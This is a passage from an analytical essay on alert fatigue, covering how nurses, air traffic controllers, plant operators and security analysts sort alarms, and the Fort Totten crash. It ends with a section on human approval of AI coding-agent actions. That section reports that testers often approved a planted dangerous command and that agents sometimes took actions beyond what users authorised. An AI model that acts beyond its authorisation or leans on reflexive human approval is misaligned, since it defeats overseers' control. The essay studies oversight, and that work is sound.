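Most of these factors fit the rule that checking an alert is worthwhile when p × L > c. A previous emergency raises p, the chance that the next alarm is real. A parent at the bedside can call for help, which reduces L, the harm that a quick visit would prevent. A nurse with one patient has less other work to interrupt, so c is smaller. The researchers similarly suggested that nurses use rules of thumb to judge how likely an alarm is to be life-threatening.

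Experience is harder to interpret because the length of a nurse's career cannot distinguish fatigue from skill. Nurses with more than a year in the job may have habituated to alarms, or may have learned which ones can wait. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports the researchers' view that chronic alarm fatigue may matter more than exposure over a few hours.

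The best evidence that nurses sort alarms skilfully is how quickly they responded to the ones that mattered. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that nurses answered actionable alarms in under a minute on average, and concludes that they were good at predicting which alarms would be important. If so, their average response to all alarms was slow mostly because they sorted them correctly. But the average for actionable alarms comes from 50 alarms at most. A quick response may also make an alarm more likely to count as actionable, because a nurse who arrives within a minute may treat a child for low oxygen who would have recovered by herself within ten.

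It is unclear how nurses could sort alarms from outside the room. In the 2015 study, most alarms about a patient's condition also sent a text message to the nurse's phone, containing only the room number and the word "monitor". Nurses who relied on the message could choose which alarms to answer based on the source and what they knew about the patient, but not on what was wrong. The bedside monitor also sounded, and the fast responses to lethal rhythms in the later study suggest that nurses could recognise at least some alarms, perhaps by ear.

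Nurses sometimes hear an alarm and decide not to respond. In *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019), observers accompanied nine nurses and recorded the alarms that the nurses noticed. For 67% of the alarms heard from outside the patient's room, the nurse chose not to respond and did not assess the patient further before deciding. Someone watching a video of the room could not have told whether the nurse had made this choice or had not heard the alarm.

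### Severity labels

Some systems sort alerts into tiers. For example, prescribing software might block an order that risks a dangerous drug interaction until the doctor gives a reason, but show only a small note for a mild interaction. Tiers are meant to let overseers ignore less important alerts without ignoring serious ones. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that tiered drug alerts have proved feasible at single sites, which does not establish that tiers change which alerts doctors accept.

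Bedside monitors already grade their alarms by severity, and staff respond much faster to the high-severity ones. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. Staff confirmed half of the high-severity alarms within 11 seconds and half of the low-severity alarms within 132 seconds.

The number of alarms affected how quickly staff confirmed them much less than severity did. Confirming a high-severity alarm took one second longer for every 128 extra alarms an hour, and confirming a low-severity one took a second longer for every 4.8. With 60 extra alarms an hour, the added delay would be about half a second for high-severity alarms and about 12 seconds for low-severity ones. This suggests that staff queue alarms by category when they are busy, prioritising urgent ones and letting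 the others wait.

These figures do not isolate the effect of the severity label, because a high-severity alarm usually involves a sicker patient, whom staff may already be watching. A confirmation also does not show that anyone assessed the patient. To measure the label's effect, a hospital would have to show the same kind of alert with a severity label in some periods and without one in others.

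### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

In US air traffic control, a conflict alert warns the controller that two aircraft are about to come closer together than the rules allow (a loss of separation). Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for a cry-wolf effect in the radar records of 497 such alerts from five facilities. They used the aircraft's tracks to work out whether each alert was true, whether either aircraft changed course and how soon, and whether a loss of separation followed.

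Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more true alerts that controllers answered late or not at all, nor did they have more losses of separation. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the cry-wolf effect, in which false alerts weaken responses to true ones, appeared to be absent.

This study improves on counts of overrides because it separates true alerts from false ones and includes an outcome that does not depend on the controller's opinion. However, it compares only five facilities, which probably also differed in traffic and staffing. Those differences could have hidden a moderate effect, and the comparison could not have detected a cry-wolf effect that was the same size at every facility.

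Controllers coped better than the laboratory results on false alarms might suggest. One possible reason is that more than half of their alerts were true, a share at which people in the laboratory mostly responded at once. On the children's ward, by contrast, 1% of alarms were actionable.

Controllers can also check an alert easily. They are already looking at the radar display, so a glance may be enough to see whether two aircraft are converging, whereas a nurse may have to leave one patient and walk to another. In experiments by Manzey and colleagues, being able to check alarms weakened the cry-wolf effect.

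Controllers often do not need the alert. Wickens and colleagues found that they frequently acted before it sounded, because they had seen the problem on the radar themselves. For these controllers, the alert is a backup to their own monitoring, so they lose little by distrusting it. Conflicts that the controller has overlooked would test the system, but the overall figures do not show how controllers respond to alerts about them.

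*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, a report for the Federal Aviation Administration, examined automation data from en-route, approach and tower facilities. It also found that controllers took no visible action on most alerts, many of which were very brief. Controllers may have nothing to respond to when an alert clears within a few seconds.

In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts away from airports need no intervention. They based this commonly used estimate on how long the alerts lasted, how many received a response and when the responses came. Because a lack of response helped to identify the nuisance alerts, the estimate can't show that controllers ignore alerts because most are nuisances, and it isn't independent evidence that they were right not to respond.

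Some systems produce far more false alerts than those Wickens and colleagues studied. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from a West African control centre over 11 months and judged 313 of them false. A cry-wolf effect is much more likely there, but the two remaining alerts are too few to show how reliably controllers respond to real conflicts.

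### Limits of log data

Differences between patients can create a cry-wolf pattern where none exists, or hide a real one. Suppose that nurses always reach a very sick child in 2 minutes and a stable one in 10, however many alarms have sounded. If stable children move around more and so set off more alarms, the records might look like this:

| Previous alarms | From very sick children | From stable children | Average response |
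|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 80% | 20% | 3.6 min |
| Many | 20% | 80% | 8.4 min |

The nurses in this example seem to slow down after many alarms, even though earlier alarms have no effect on them. If very sick children instead set off more alarms, the same nurses would seem to speed up, which could hide real fatigue. Researchers can adjust for a diagnosis or type of care, but not for a nurse's unrecorded impression that a child looks unwell.

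Determining which alerts were true takes a lot of work. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) stored every heart trace, pressure reading and alarm from 461 adults in intensive care. Nurse scientists then classified 12,671 alarms about heart rhythm, which is only one kind of alarm. At one minute each, this would take 211 hours.

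Even after such a review, the number of important events is usually small. If nurses responded promptly to 45 of 50 actionable alarms, their hit rate would be 90%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 79% to 96%, so researchers could not tell a slight decline in performance from chance variation.

Many alarms also stop before anyone could reach the patient. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, a 2026 study of a newborn unit in Kenya, recorded 565,413 alarms, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. Counting each of these as unanswered would make nurses appear negligent even if they responded promptly to every alarm.

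Alarms that staff have switched off never sound, so they don't appear in logs. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found that 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts from wearable monitors reported mainly negative effects. In some of the projects it covers, staff or researchers disabled the alarms because they knew from earlier experience that nurses could not cope with them. The response rate for the remaining alarms might then be high even though staff had filtered out the rest in advance.

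A record of what someone did with an alert rarely shows whether they read it. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* recorded how intensive-care nurses responded to alarms before and after receiving a training manual. The share of effective responses rose from 39% to 47%. All other responses counted as ineffective, including silencing an alarm, responding late, ignoring it, and deactivating it without looking for the cause. That category may therefore include alarms that nobody read and alarms that a nurse read and left for later.

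Nurses' accounts suggest that ignoring alarms is common. Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, cite a study in which 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. That figure does not show how much the nurses knew about an alarm when they silenced it.

The time between an alert's appearance and its dismissal could indicate how much of it was read. A doctor who closes a 30-word drug alert after a third of a second cannot have read all of it, though she may have recognised it from its layout or first word. If she closes it after five seconds, she may have read it carefully or been talking to the patient.

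## Interviews, workplace observation and accident investigations

Logs and video can show how long an overseer took to answer an alert, but they seldom show why the overseer did not respond to one. Some researchers have therefore interviewed overseers or sat beside them at work. They have found that overseers sort alerts in ways that logs barely record. For example, an operator may ignore an alarm because he knows that a repair crew has just set it off. Accident investigators, by contrast, begin with an alert they know mattered and have to work out how people understood it at the time.

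### Nuclear operators who rearranged their alarms

For *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant* (2000), Mumaw, Roth and colleagues carried out a series of field studies of how operators at two nuclear power plants monitor a plant that is running normally. The operators' main difficulty was picking out the findings that mattered from a noisy background and following them up, rather than spotting a faint sign of trouble against a quiet one.

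Mumaw and colleagues emphasise knowledge-driven monitoring, in which operators use what they know about the state of the plant to decide where to look and what a reading means, instead of reacting to whatever lights up. For example, a low-pressure alarm on a pipe is a nuisance alert if a crew has drained the pipe for repairs, but it may be the first sign of a leak if nobody has. The alarm looks the same in both cases, so a clearer display would not help an operator who did not know about the repairs.

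Operators also adapted their displays and alarms to make this easier. Their strategies had four aims, which these invented examples illustrate:

- Making important information stand out, for instance by giving a critical reading a screen of its own.
- Reducing meaningless change, for instance by silencing an alarm that flickers on and off around its limit.
- Creating new information, for instance by setting an alarm to sound when a tank reaches the level at which someone has to close a valve.
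- Letting the display do some of the mental work, for instance by leaving a marker on a switch as a reminder.

These strategies make filtering and categorising hard to separate. An operator who silences a flickering alarm filters out its later alerts without seeing them, but she decided to do so after working out why it was flickering. A researcher who read only the next day's log would see the filtering but not the judgement behind it.

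The danger is that an alarm can stay off after the reason for turning it off is gone. If a worn valve was making the pressure fluctuate and someone replaces the valve, the alarm becomes informative again, but the next shift may not know that it is off.

Operators at the two plants had similar difficulties and strategies even though their control-room interfaces differed, which suggests that the strategies come from the job rather than from the flaws of a particular interface. The studies covered normal running, so they provide little evidence about emergencies, when alarms may arrive by the hundred. Researchers can observe people using a strategy, but to measure its harm they would also have to count the real events it hid.

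### Expected alarms in a railway control room

In *Alarm handling for health monitoring*, Dadashi, Wilson and colleagues (2016) observed a London control room whose operators supply electricity to railway tracks and cut it off when crews need to work on them. Six operators, half of the room's staff, took part. Over 18 hours of day and night shifts, a researcher filmed each alarm and noted what the operator was using in every 15-second interval. After clearing each alarm, the operator explained what he had done and chose from a list of coping strategies.

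Only 22 alarms occurred. Eleven were expected, meaning that the operator knew that testing or maintenance would set them off, and 11 were unexpected.

| | Expected alarms | Unexpected alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Average handling time (calculated from the intervals) | about 40 seconds | about 80 seconds |
| Intervals in which the operator used the telephone | 59% | 13% |
| Intervals in which he used the main display area | 22% | 52% |

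Operators clearly categorised alarms as expected or unexpected. They searched the display for the cause of an unexpected alarm, but when they expected an alarm, they already had a cause in mind and mostly talked to the maintenance team.

An operator may attribute a real fault to maintenance work in the same area. The operators said this had happened, and that it would have caused major problems if they had not quickly noticed the difference. They thought the risk was greatest at night, when planned work causes most of the alarms.

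The assumption that maintenance caused an alarm is usually correct, which makes it hard to give up. If work in one area sets off five alarms a night, and a real fault there sets off one every 100 nights, an alarm from that area has a 1 in 501 chance of being a real fault. Presuming maintenance would therefore give the operator the most correct guesses. But a crew may be on the track, so the harm from a wrong guess could easily justify a phone call for every alarm.

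The room had little more than one alarm an hour, so overload cannot explain this sorting. Operators complained instead about dealing with an alarm while busy with other work, particularly at peak times. Dadashi and colleagues suggest that the quiet night shifts may cause a loss of vigilance.

The study reports "filtering and categorising" as a single strategy, so its findings do not distinguish one from the other. Operators used this strategy when they first noticed an alarm, sorting cues such as the colour of the alarm banner, the abbreviation for the type of fault and the location. Some of these cues are surface features and others carry meaning. The operators also chose from a list that the researcher had explained to them beforehand, which may have led them to describe their work in the researcher's terms.

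Too much information seemed to delay operators more than too little. They said that six of the unexpected alarms gave them too much information and five gave them too little, and the six took about twice as long to handle. Operators may have been quicker at finding missing facts than at sorting through surplus ones. But they judged the alarms afterwards, and an alarm that took a long time to understand may have seemed more cluttered as a result.

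The differences in the table are large, but less certain than the paper's statistical tests suggest. The tests treat all 88 intervals as independent observations, but the intervals come from only 22 alarms and six people, and an operator who is on the phone in one interval is likely to be on it in the next.

### Security alerts with an innocent explanation

Security analysts also rely on knowing what is normal locally. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres and interviewed 21 from seven centres. The title comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of his centre's alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them".

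Other interviewees explained that "false positive" covered two kinds of alarm. Some alarms reported a security event that had not happened. Many more were benign triggers, which correctly matched their rule but had a legitimate cause. One analyst said that rules for spotting outdated versions of Java were always right, and produced very many alarms because so many companies still ran those versions.

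In another example, a customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes a table of data, and attackers sometimes type it into web forms, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The analysts could not switch off the rule that triggered the alarm, because it might also catch a real attack.

This distinction may explain why studies disagree about false positives. Fourteen of the 20 people surveyed agreed that their tools frequently produce them, and two disagreed, but an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues reported that analysts did not consider them a significant problem. An analyst who counts only the detector's mistakes could reasonably report few false positives, while one who counts every alarm that needs no action could report thousands.

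The two kinds also need different remedies. A better detection rule can reduce alarms about events that never happened, but recognising a benign trigger requires knowledge of the organisation. One interviewee's team investigated a surge of unusual network traffic that the networking team, who sat beside them, could not explain. The cause was a new security tool that someone had installed without telling them. Analysts who work for outside companies can know even less about the organisation, since some customers will not show them a diagram of the network.

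Analysts seem to sort alerts by both source and category. Alahmadi and colleagues found that analysts start with alarms from the tools they trust. The remaining alarms wait in a queue, and are effectively filtered out if the analyst never reaches them. In the survey, 58% said they processed alerts using their knowledge of normal network activity, and 47% said they went by the severity rating. Eleven of the 20 agreed that they sometimes relied on experience and intuition to detect attacks instead of monitoring alerts.

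Ndichu and colleagues list similar habits among analysts who face a steady stream of poor alerts: suppressing whole groups of alerts with blanket rules, skimming by severity, and relying too much on the severity scores that tools assign. Suppression rules filter alerts, while a severity score lets an analyst categorise an alert without reading the rest of it. An attacker could exploit either habit by triggering only alerts that analysts usually dismiss.

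Analysts at companies that monitor other organisations' networks had a reason to be less sceptical of alarms, because their employers may face fines or look incompetent if they miss an attack. One engineer said that most analysts were afraid not to report an alarm to the customer, so they reported a lot of them "to be on the safe side". This passed on false alarms that the analysts had been hired to filter out. In signal detection terms, the analysts lowered their criterion because they faced the consequences of a miss, while the customer dealt with most of the consequences of a false alarm.

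A sample of 21 people is too small to establish how common benign triggers are. Log analysis is better suited to that. Yang and colleagues, for example, analysed 115 million alerts logged over four years. Alahmadi and colleagues also recruited through senior managers, and some organisations asked to see the survey questions before passing them on. At one centre, the researchers interviewed several people together, and an analyst who closed alerts unread might not admit it in front of colleagues.

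### Nurses who silence a familiar alarm

For *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (2025), Zhu, Wei and colleagues interviewed 27 intensive-care nurses at three teaching hospitals in south-west China. One nurse said that when a patient had been on the unit for several days and the same alarm kept sounding, she just pressed the button to silence it without checking.

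She was using the patient and the sound of the alarm. Both are surface features, so this is close to filtering, but she had presumably learned over several days what that sound meant in that patient. The rule fails if the patient develops a new problem that sets off the same alarm.

The same nurse described a patient whose alarms were mostly false until his blood pressure suddenly dropped. She had left the alarm on, and said that he might have died if she had muted it. Although alarms annoyed her and she often wanted to silence them, she believed that nurses should never turn them off. Her stated principles do not match the practice she described, and an interviewer who had asked about only one of them would have formed a very different picture.

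Another nurse described a case with a worse outcome. A colleague had her back to a patient when his blood pressure fell, and she did not notice in time because somebody had silenced the blood-pressure alarm. Doctors resuscitated the patient, but he did not recover as well as they had hoped. The story is second-hand and doesn't include whether the person who silenced the alarm had checked the patient first.

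Some of the sorting was careful. Experienced nurses said they could identify the machine from an alarm's sound and judge the urgency from its tone and colour. One could predict which drug pump would sound next because she knew what each patient was receiving. Another prepared the next bag of fluid and changed it just before the pump ran out, so the alarm never sounded. One nurse responded at once if an urgent alarm interrupted his work, but otherwise he finished the task first.

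New nurses had more trouble with alarms. Several recalled searching for the machine that was sounding, or stopping what they were doing for any alarm because they could not judge which ones mattered. This may explain the video finding that first-year nurses answered alarms faster. Others said newcomers sometimes didn't realise an alarm was sounding right beside them. A count of missed alarms would not distinguish newcomers who don't notice an alarm from experienced nurses who silence a familiar one.

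When staff are tired, even that brief recognition can disappear. One nurse remembered a night when a heart-rate alarm sounded and he "just mechanically pressed the mute button". He said he would have called the doctor or adjusted the alarm's limits if he had been feeling better.

Zhu and colleagues explain this with a theory of mental workload. In their account, new nurses lack the knowledge to manage alarms, experienced nurses reach a balance, and too much work overloads them, which triggers alarm fatigue. The researchers chose the theory before they began and sorted the interviews to fit it, so the interviews illustrate the theory but don't test it. They did not measure the nurses' workload or watch them respond to alarms.

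### Public-health reviewers who stopped using their alerts

Overseers sometimes give up on a whole alert system. Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, checks public-health data such as counts of cases and hospital admissions for signs of an outbreak or a reporting error. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's attempt to do this with alerts.

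Their software compared each new figure with the recent average for the same series and raised an alert if the difference was unusually large. The problem was the volume of data, which reached five million points a day. If the figures varied by chance along a bell curve, flagging anything more than three standard deviations from the average would raise about 13,500 alerts a day even if nothing was wrong. In practice, the reviewers got tens of thousands, and the ones they checked gave them little reason to check more.

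The group's three reviewers abandoned the alerts and searched the data by hand, using their intuition about where something might be happening, for example because of a story in the news. They could choose to do this because nobody required them to spend a fixed amount of time on the alerts. Their choice may well have been rational under the rule that an alert is worth checking only when p × L > c.

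Like the nuclear operators, the reviewers were now using their own knowledge to decide where to look. But an operator can know about all the repairs planned for a shift, whereas the reviewers' knowledge came from the news, which covers some places far more than others. The reviewers missed important events, especially in smaller regions. They also missed events in some types of data because those types did not appear first on the screen, which is filtering in the strict sense.

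Joshi and colleagues argue that if engineers keep tuning alerts until reviewers find them useful, the system will mainly report the kinds of problem that reviewers already know about. Reviewers judge an alert useful when they recognise the problem it reports, and over several rounds engineers adjust the thresholds to produce more alerts of that sort and fewer of the rest. For example, if reviewers know that some hospitals report late after weekends, the tuned system would reliably catch the jump in Monday's figures. But it might raise no alert when a county's numbers drift slowly towards zero because a laboratory has closed, and reviewers would not know to report the omission.

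Tuning a detector to reviewers' expectations in this way builds their categories into it, so cases that would surprise them never reach them. Reviewers who categorise alerts themselves can still notice one that does not fit.

Changing thresholds also meant that when a day's alerts were uninteresting, reviewers could not tell whether little was happening in public health or the thresholds were wrong.

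The group replaced the alerts with a ranking. Software scores each data point by how far it departs from what the reviewers expect and shows the most unusual first. Reviewers can stop when the items become unimportant, so nobody has to choose a threshold. Joshi and colleagues report that reviewers worked 54 times faster than with alert-based methods. However, the people who designed the new system also wrote the account of why the old one failed, and three reviewers in one organisation are limited evidence for a general rule about alerts.

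### How far overseers can explain their own decisions

People can only report what they know about their own thinking. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from that centre, asked whether each one indicated a true security problem, and then asked why. The employees decided correctly in 83% of cases but seldom gave a correct justification.

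This is to be expected if experienced analysts recognise familiar patterns without reasoning through them, but also if some of them guessed from the base rate. If five in six of the alarms had been false, a person who called every alarm false would have scored 83% without reading any of them. In both cases, an analyst's explanation is a poor guide to how the analyst reached the decision, and researchers who rely on interviews may be collecting plausible reasons that people thought of afterwards.

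The wording of a question can change people's answers even when they know what they do. Kamuyalo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Clinical Alarm–Related Behaviors and Their Associated Factors*, surveyed 434 nurses in critical-care units at five hospitals in Malawi. On a scale from 1 ("never") to 5 ("always"), the nurses rated themselves 4.5 on average for responding to alarms immediately and 4.3 for responding to all alarms in their area.

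The researchers also asked nurses whether they left an alarm unanswered if they believed it was false, and whether they muted or turned off alarms that were often false. They reversed the scale so that a higher score meant better behaviour. The average for each question was 2.8, slightly below the middle of the scale, so many nurses must at least sometimes have ignored or muted alarms. Ignoring suspected false alarms conflicts with the nurses' earlier answers that they responded to "all" alarms. Perhaps they did not count suspected false alarms in those answers, or perhaps the first pair of questions made the desirable answer too obvious.

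The survey was anonymous and online, which should have encouraged honesty, but Kamuyalo and colleagues accept that nurses may still have exaggerated their good behaviour. The reported average overall score of 68.9 out of 85 also needs care, because the averages for the 17 questions add up to only about 65.

More experienced nurses had lower scores, and so did nurses who knew more about alarms. Kamuyalo and colleagues suggest that experienced nurses may have become desensitised and that nurses do not always apply what they know. Another possible explanation is that the scoring counts responding to every alarm as ideal, so a nurse who correctly recognises a false alarm and leaves it scores lower than one who responds. Knowledgeable nurses may also have answered more candidly. Units with an alarm protocol scored about 4.5 points higher, but because a protocol sets out what nurses ought to do,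 it could improve their answers without changing their behaviour.

Researchers can also apply a claim about one group of overseers to another without new evidence. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, describe submarine crews who learn to ignore security alerts, some of which are present from installation and never clear. The description is plausible, but it comes from a design proposal that cites analysts and nurses as parallels and reports no observations of submarine crews.

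### The Fort Totten collision

Accident investigators can examine recorded data and equipment as well as what people tell them. On 22 June 2009, a Metrorail train in Washington ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the driver of the moving train. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010).

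Metrorail detects trains by sending an electrical signal through the rails of each section of track. A train's wheels short the signal, which shows that the section is occupied. After workers replaced a component on 17 June, the circuit in one section detected almost none of the trains that crossed it. When a section seems empty, the control system sends no speed command to a train inside it, and the train's allowed speed falls to zero.

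For five days, trains entered this section fast enough to roll out the other side. On 22 June, one entered at only about 25 miles an hour and stopped completely inside it. The control system then directed the next train forward as though the track were clear.

The control centre's software could detect this kind of fault. It tracked each train from section to section and raised an alarm when a section that should have contained a train registered as empty. Under its rules, trains crossing the faulty section should have set off this alarm. But the software raised about 3,000 such alarms a week across the whole network, along with about 5,000 for the opposite fault, in which an empty section registers as occupied. Together, these averaged one alarm every 76 seconds.

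Most of the alarms came from about 100 of the network's 3,000 circuits, many of which switched on and off with no train nearby. The transit authority had therefore classed both kinds of alarm as minor. Staff had to acknowledge and delete major alarms by hand, but the computer did both for any minor alarm that nobody acknowledged within 60 seconds.

The organisation did part of the filtering in this case. It had discarded a whole type of alarm in advance because most were harmless, but that type included the one fault that could hide a train. According to a *Washington Post* report by Tyson (2010), an investigator said that workers in the control centre were not acknowledging the alarms. The workers may still have seen them. The computer would clear each alarm anyway, so a controller who read one and thought it unimportant had no reason to press a key.

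NTSB investigators rebuilt the controllers' displays from stored data, so they could establish how many alarms there were, how the software treated them and what the screens showed. *NTSB hearing on Ft Totten* reproduces the board's conclusion that controllers could not have been expected to know about the coming collision, given the system's design and the high number of track-circuit alarms it routinely produced.

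Train drivers had also seen a sign of the fault, because their speed commands briefly vanished in that section. According to IEEE Spectrum's *US Safety Board Determines DC Metro Crash Was Failure*, they did not report it because such losses were common. The driver of the stopped train told investigators that he had attributed the zero speed command to the train ahead of him. This is good evidence of categorising, because he noticed the signal, gave it the usual explanation and acted on it.

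The driver of the other train died, so what she thought is much less certain. A passenger remembered her announcing at an earlier stop that there was a train ahead, but tests showed that she could not have seen one from there. The NTSB inferred that she had probably assumed it from experience, and that she had come to trust the automatic system because it had so often stopped her train safely. The inference is reasonable and fits research on reliance, but it rests on one remark and on what a typical driver would have learned. She applied the emergency brake once the stopped train came into view, but it was too late.

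### Hindsight and the alert that mattered

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was. It is especially strong with alerts because an investigator can go straight to the one that turned out to be true. Unlike anyone who reads about Fort Totten now, the controllers there did not know which circuit had failed, and they received 8,000 alarms a week. At five minutes each, checking only the 3,000 alarms about undetected trains would have taken 250 hours a week, the work of about six full-time staff.

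Accidents are also a selected sample. At the usual rate, Metrorail's computer would have deleted about 400,000 of these alarms in a year, and investigators examined the practice closely only after a collision. To find out how risky it was to dismiss them, someone would have to examine a random sample of dismissed alarms from ordinary weeks and count how many indicated a dangerous fault.

Hindsight is more useful for finding checks that would have worked before anyone knew the outcome. A controller could learn very little from a single alarm, but the stored data showed a clear pattern of a circuit losing detection of nearly every train for five days. The authority already had software for finding such patterns, which it improved and used more widely after the accident. Tyson also reports that two work crews had been at the site in the five days before the collision, and that a test developed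 after a near-collision in 2005 would have shown them that the circuit was not detecting trains. Neither check would have required controllers to pay closer attention to each alarm.

Accounts that give only the outcome support far fewer conclusions, and one example is Alahmadi and colleagues' account of a 2013 theft from the American retailer Target. They write that attackers installed malicious software on Target's network to steal customers' card details. The company had bought a $1.6 million detection system months earlier, which detected the software and raised an alarm. Security staff in Bangalore passed the alarm on to a team in Minneapolis, which took no action. The system could have deleted the software automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off.

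Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the alarm. Switching off automatic deletion is consistent with distrust, though the researchers note that many centres do this to avoid disrupting the business by mistake. The team could also have left the alarm in a queue, or read it and judged it to be a benign trigger. The Bangalore team, at least, had taken it seriously enough to escalate it. To find out what happened in Minneapolis, an investigator would need to know who opened the alarm, what else was in the queue that day, and how many earlier escalations from Bangalore had come to nothing.

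## Approval of actions proposed by AI agents

A permission prompt lets a person allow or deny an action that an AI agent has proposed. For example, a programmer might tell a coding agent to fix a failing test, and the agent might show a command that deletes a folder and wait for an answer. The overseer is usually the person who gave the agent the task.

When an AI agent requests permission for an action, its work stops until someone answers, whereas a monitored patient or industrial plant carries on whether or not anyone answers an alarm about a suspected fault. A nurse who silences an alarm without reading it leaves the patient's condition unchanged, but a programmer who clicks "allow" without reading the prompt makes the action happen. Leaving the prompt unanswered is safe, but the job does not get done.

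Alarms also depend on some evidence of trouble, such as a reading that has crossed a limit, whereas many approval prompts depend only on the type of action. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks by default before it runs commands or modifies files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users see prompts for routine commands as well as destructive ones, so they can infer very little about the danger from the appearance of a prompt.

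In signal detection terms, the event to detect is an action the user would not want. Denying it is a hit, allowing it is a miss, and denying an acceptable action is a false alarm.

### Anthropic's planted command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how often people deny a dangerous action. The company hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text was changed, so approving it did no harm.

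Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 16%) blocked the command. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews actions in the user's place. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), and its block rate stayed flat regardless of session length. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that it allowed.

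Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts in real use, and Anthropic suggests that many users are "clicking through reflexively". In an earlier post, Anthropic gave a figure of 93% and called the problem approval fatigue. Like doctors' override rates, these percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the actions were acceptable. The planted command is better evidence because the correct response was known.

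### What the low block rate could mean

The post does not report how often testers denied harmless commands. Without that false-alarm rate, readers cannot tell whether testers were bad at recognising danger (low d′) or needed a lot of evidence before denying anything (high β). The table shows three possibilities, assuming the usual bell curves of equal width.

| Harmless commands denied (assumed) | Dangerous commands denied | d′ | β |
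|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 13.6% | 0 | 1 |
| 3% | 13.6% | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.1% | 13.6% | 2.0 | 65 |

In the first row, testers deny commands at random and may not be reading them. In the last row, they are perceptive but hardly ever convinced that a command is dangerous, like the attentive overseer in the earlier example whose alerts were nearly all false. The middle row uses the 3% denial rate from real use, but those users were doing different work.

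The command was described as "clearly dangerous", which favours the explanation that many testers did not read it. If anyone who reads a command can see the danger, a reader's d′ should be well above 2, and even a very strict criterion should not produce so many misses. But the post does not print the commands, and the classifier allowed 11% of them, so the danger in some may have been less obvious.

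The fall from 17% to 5% also has more than one possible explanation. The post does not say that the planted command's position was random. If careful testers block 29% of dangerous commands and hurried ones block 5%, however long they have been working, an early group with equal numbers of both will block 17%. If only hurried testers get through 50 prompts before the planted one appears, the late group will block 5%, although nobody has become less careful. The classifier's steady rate suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognise, but it does not show that the mix of testers stayed the same.

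If the position was random, the decline probably occurred within individuals. They may have habituated to the prompts or grown tired. They may also have concluded, reasonably, that a session with 50 harmless commands was unlikely to contain a dangerous one. That expectation could make them require stronger evidence before judging a command dangerous and stop looking sooner, as happens with rare targets in visual search.

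The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose from a mistake. A programmer whose own files were at risk might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. Most programmers also see far more prompts over a year than anyone sees in one session.

Anthropic published the results to justify making auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans. It also reports that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more code changes, so it had a commercial reason to prefer results that favoured auto mode. The company chose both the test and what to report from it, though this does not make the numbers wrong.

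The new post gives no false-alarm rate for the classifier either, but Anthropic's earlier post gives error rates for the version tested then. That version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. That post says that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and that it should not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

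Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review in May and June 2026. An AI model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and if they kept manual approval for riskier work, such as changes to a live database, those sessions would contain more serious harm even if both kinds of review were equally good.

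### Why users reject more plans than actions

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic treats this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely, but the difference could have other explanations.

The first is surface category. A plan looks different from a permission prompt and appears less often, so users may have learned to click through permission prompts but stop for plans. This would be close to filtering, because users would decide whether to read a message based on its format.

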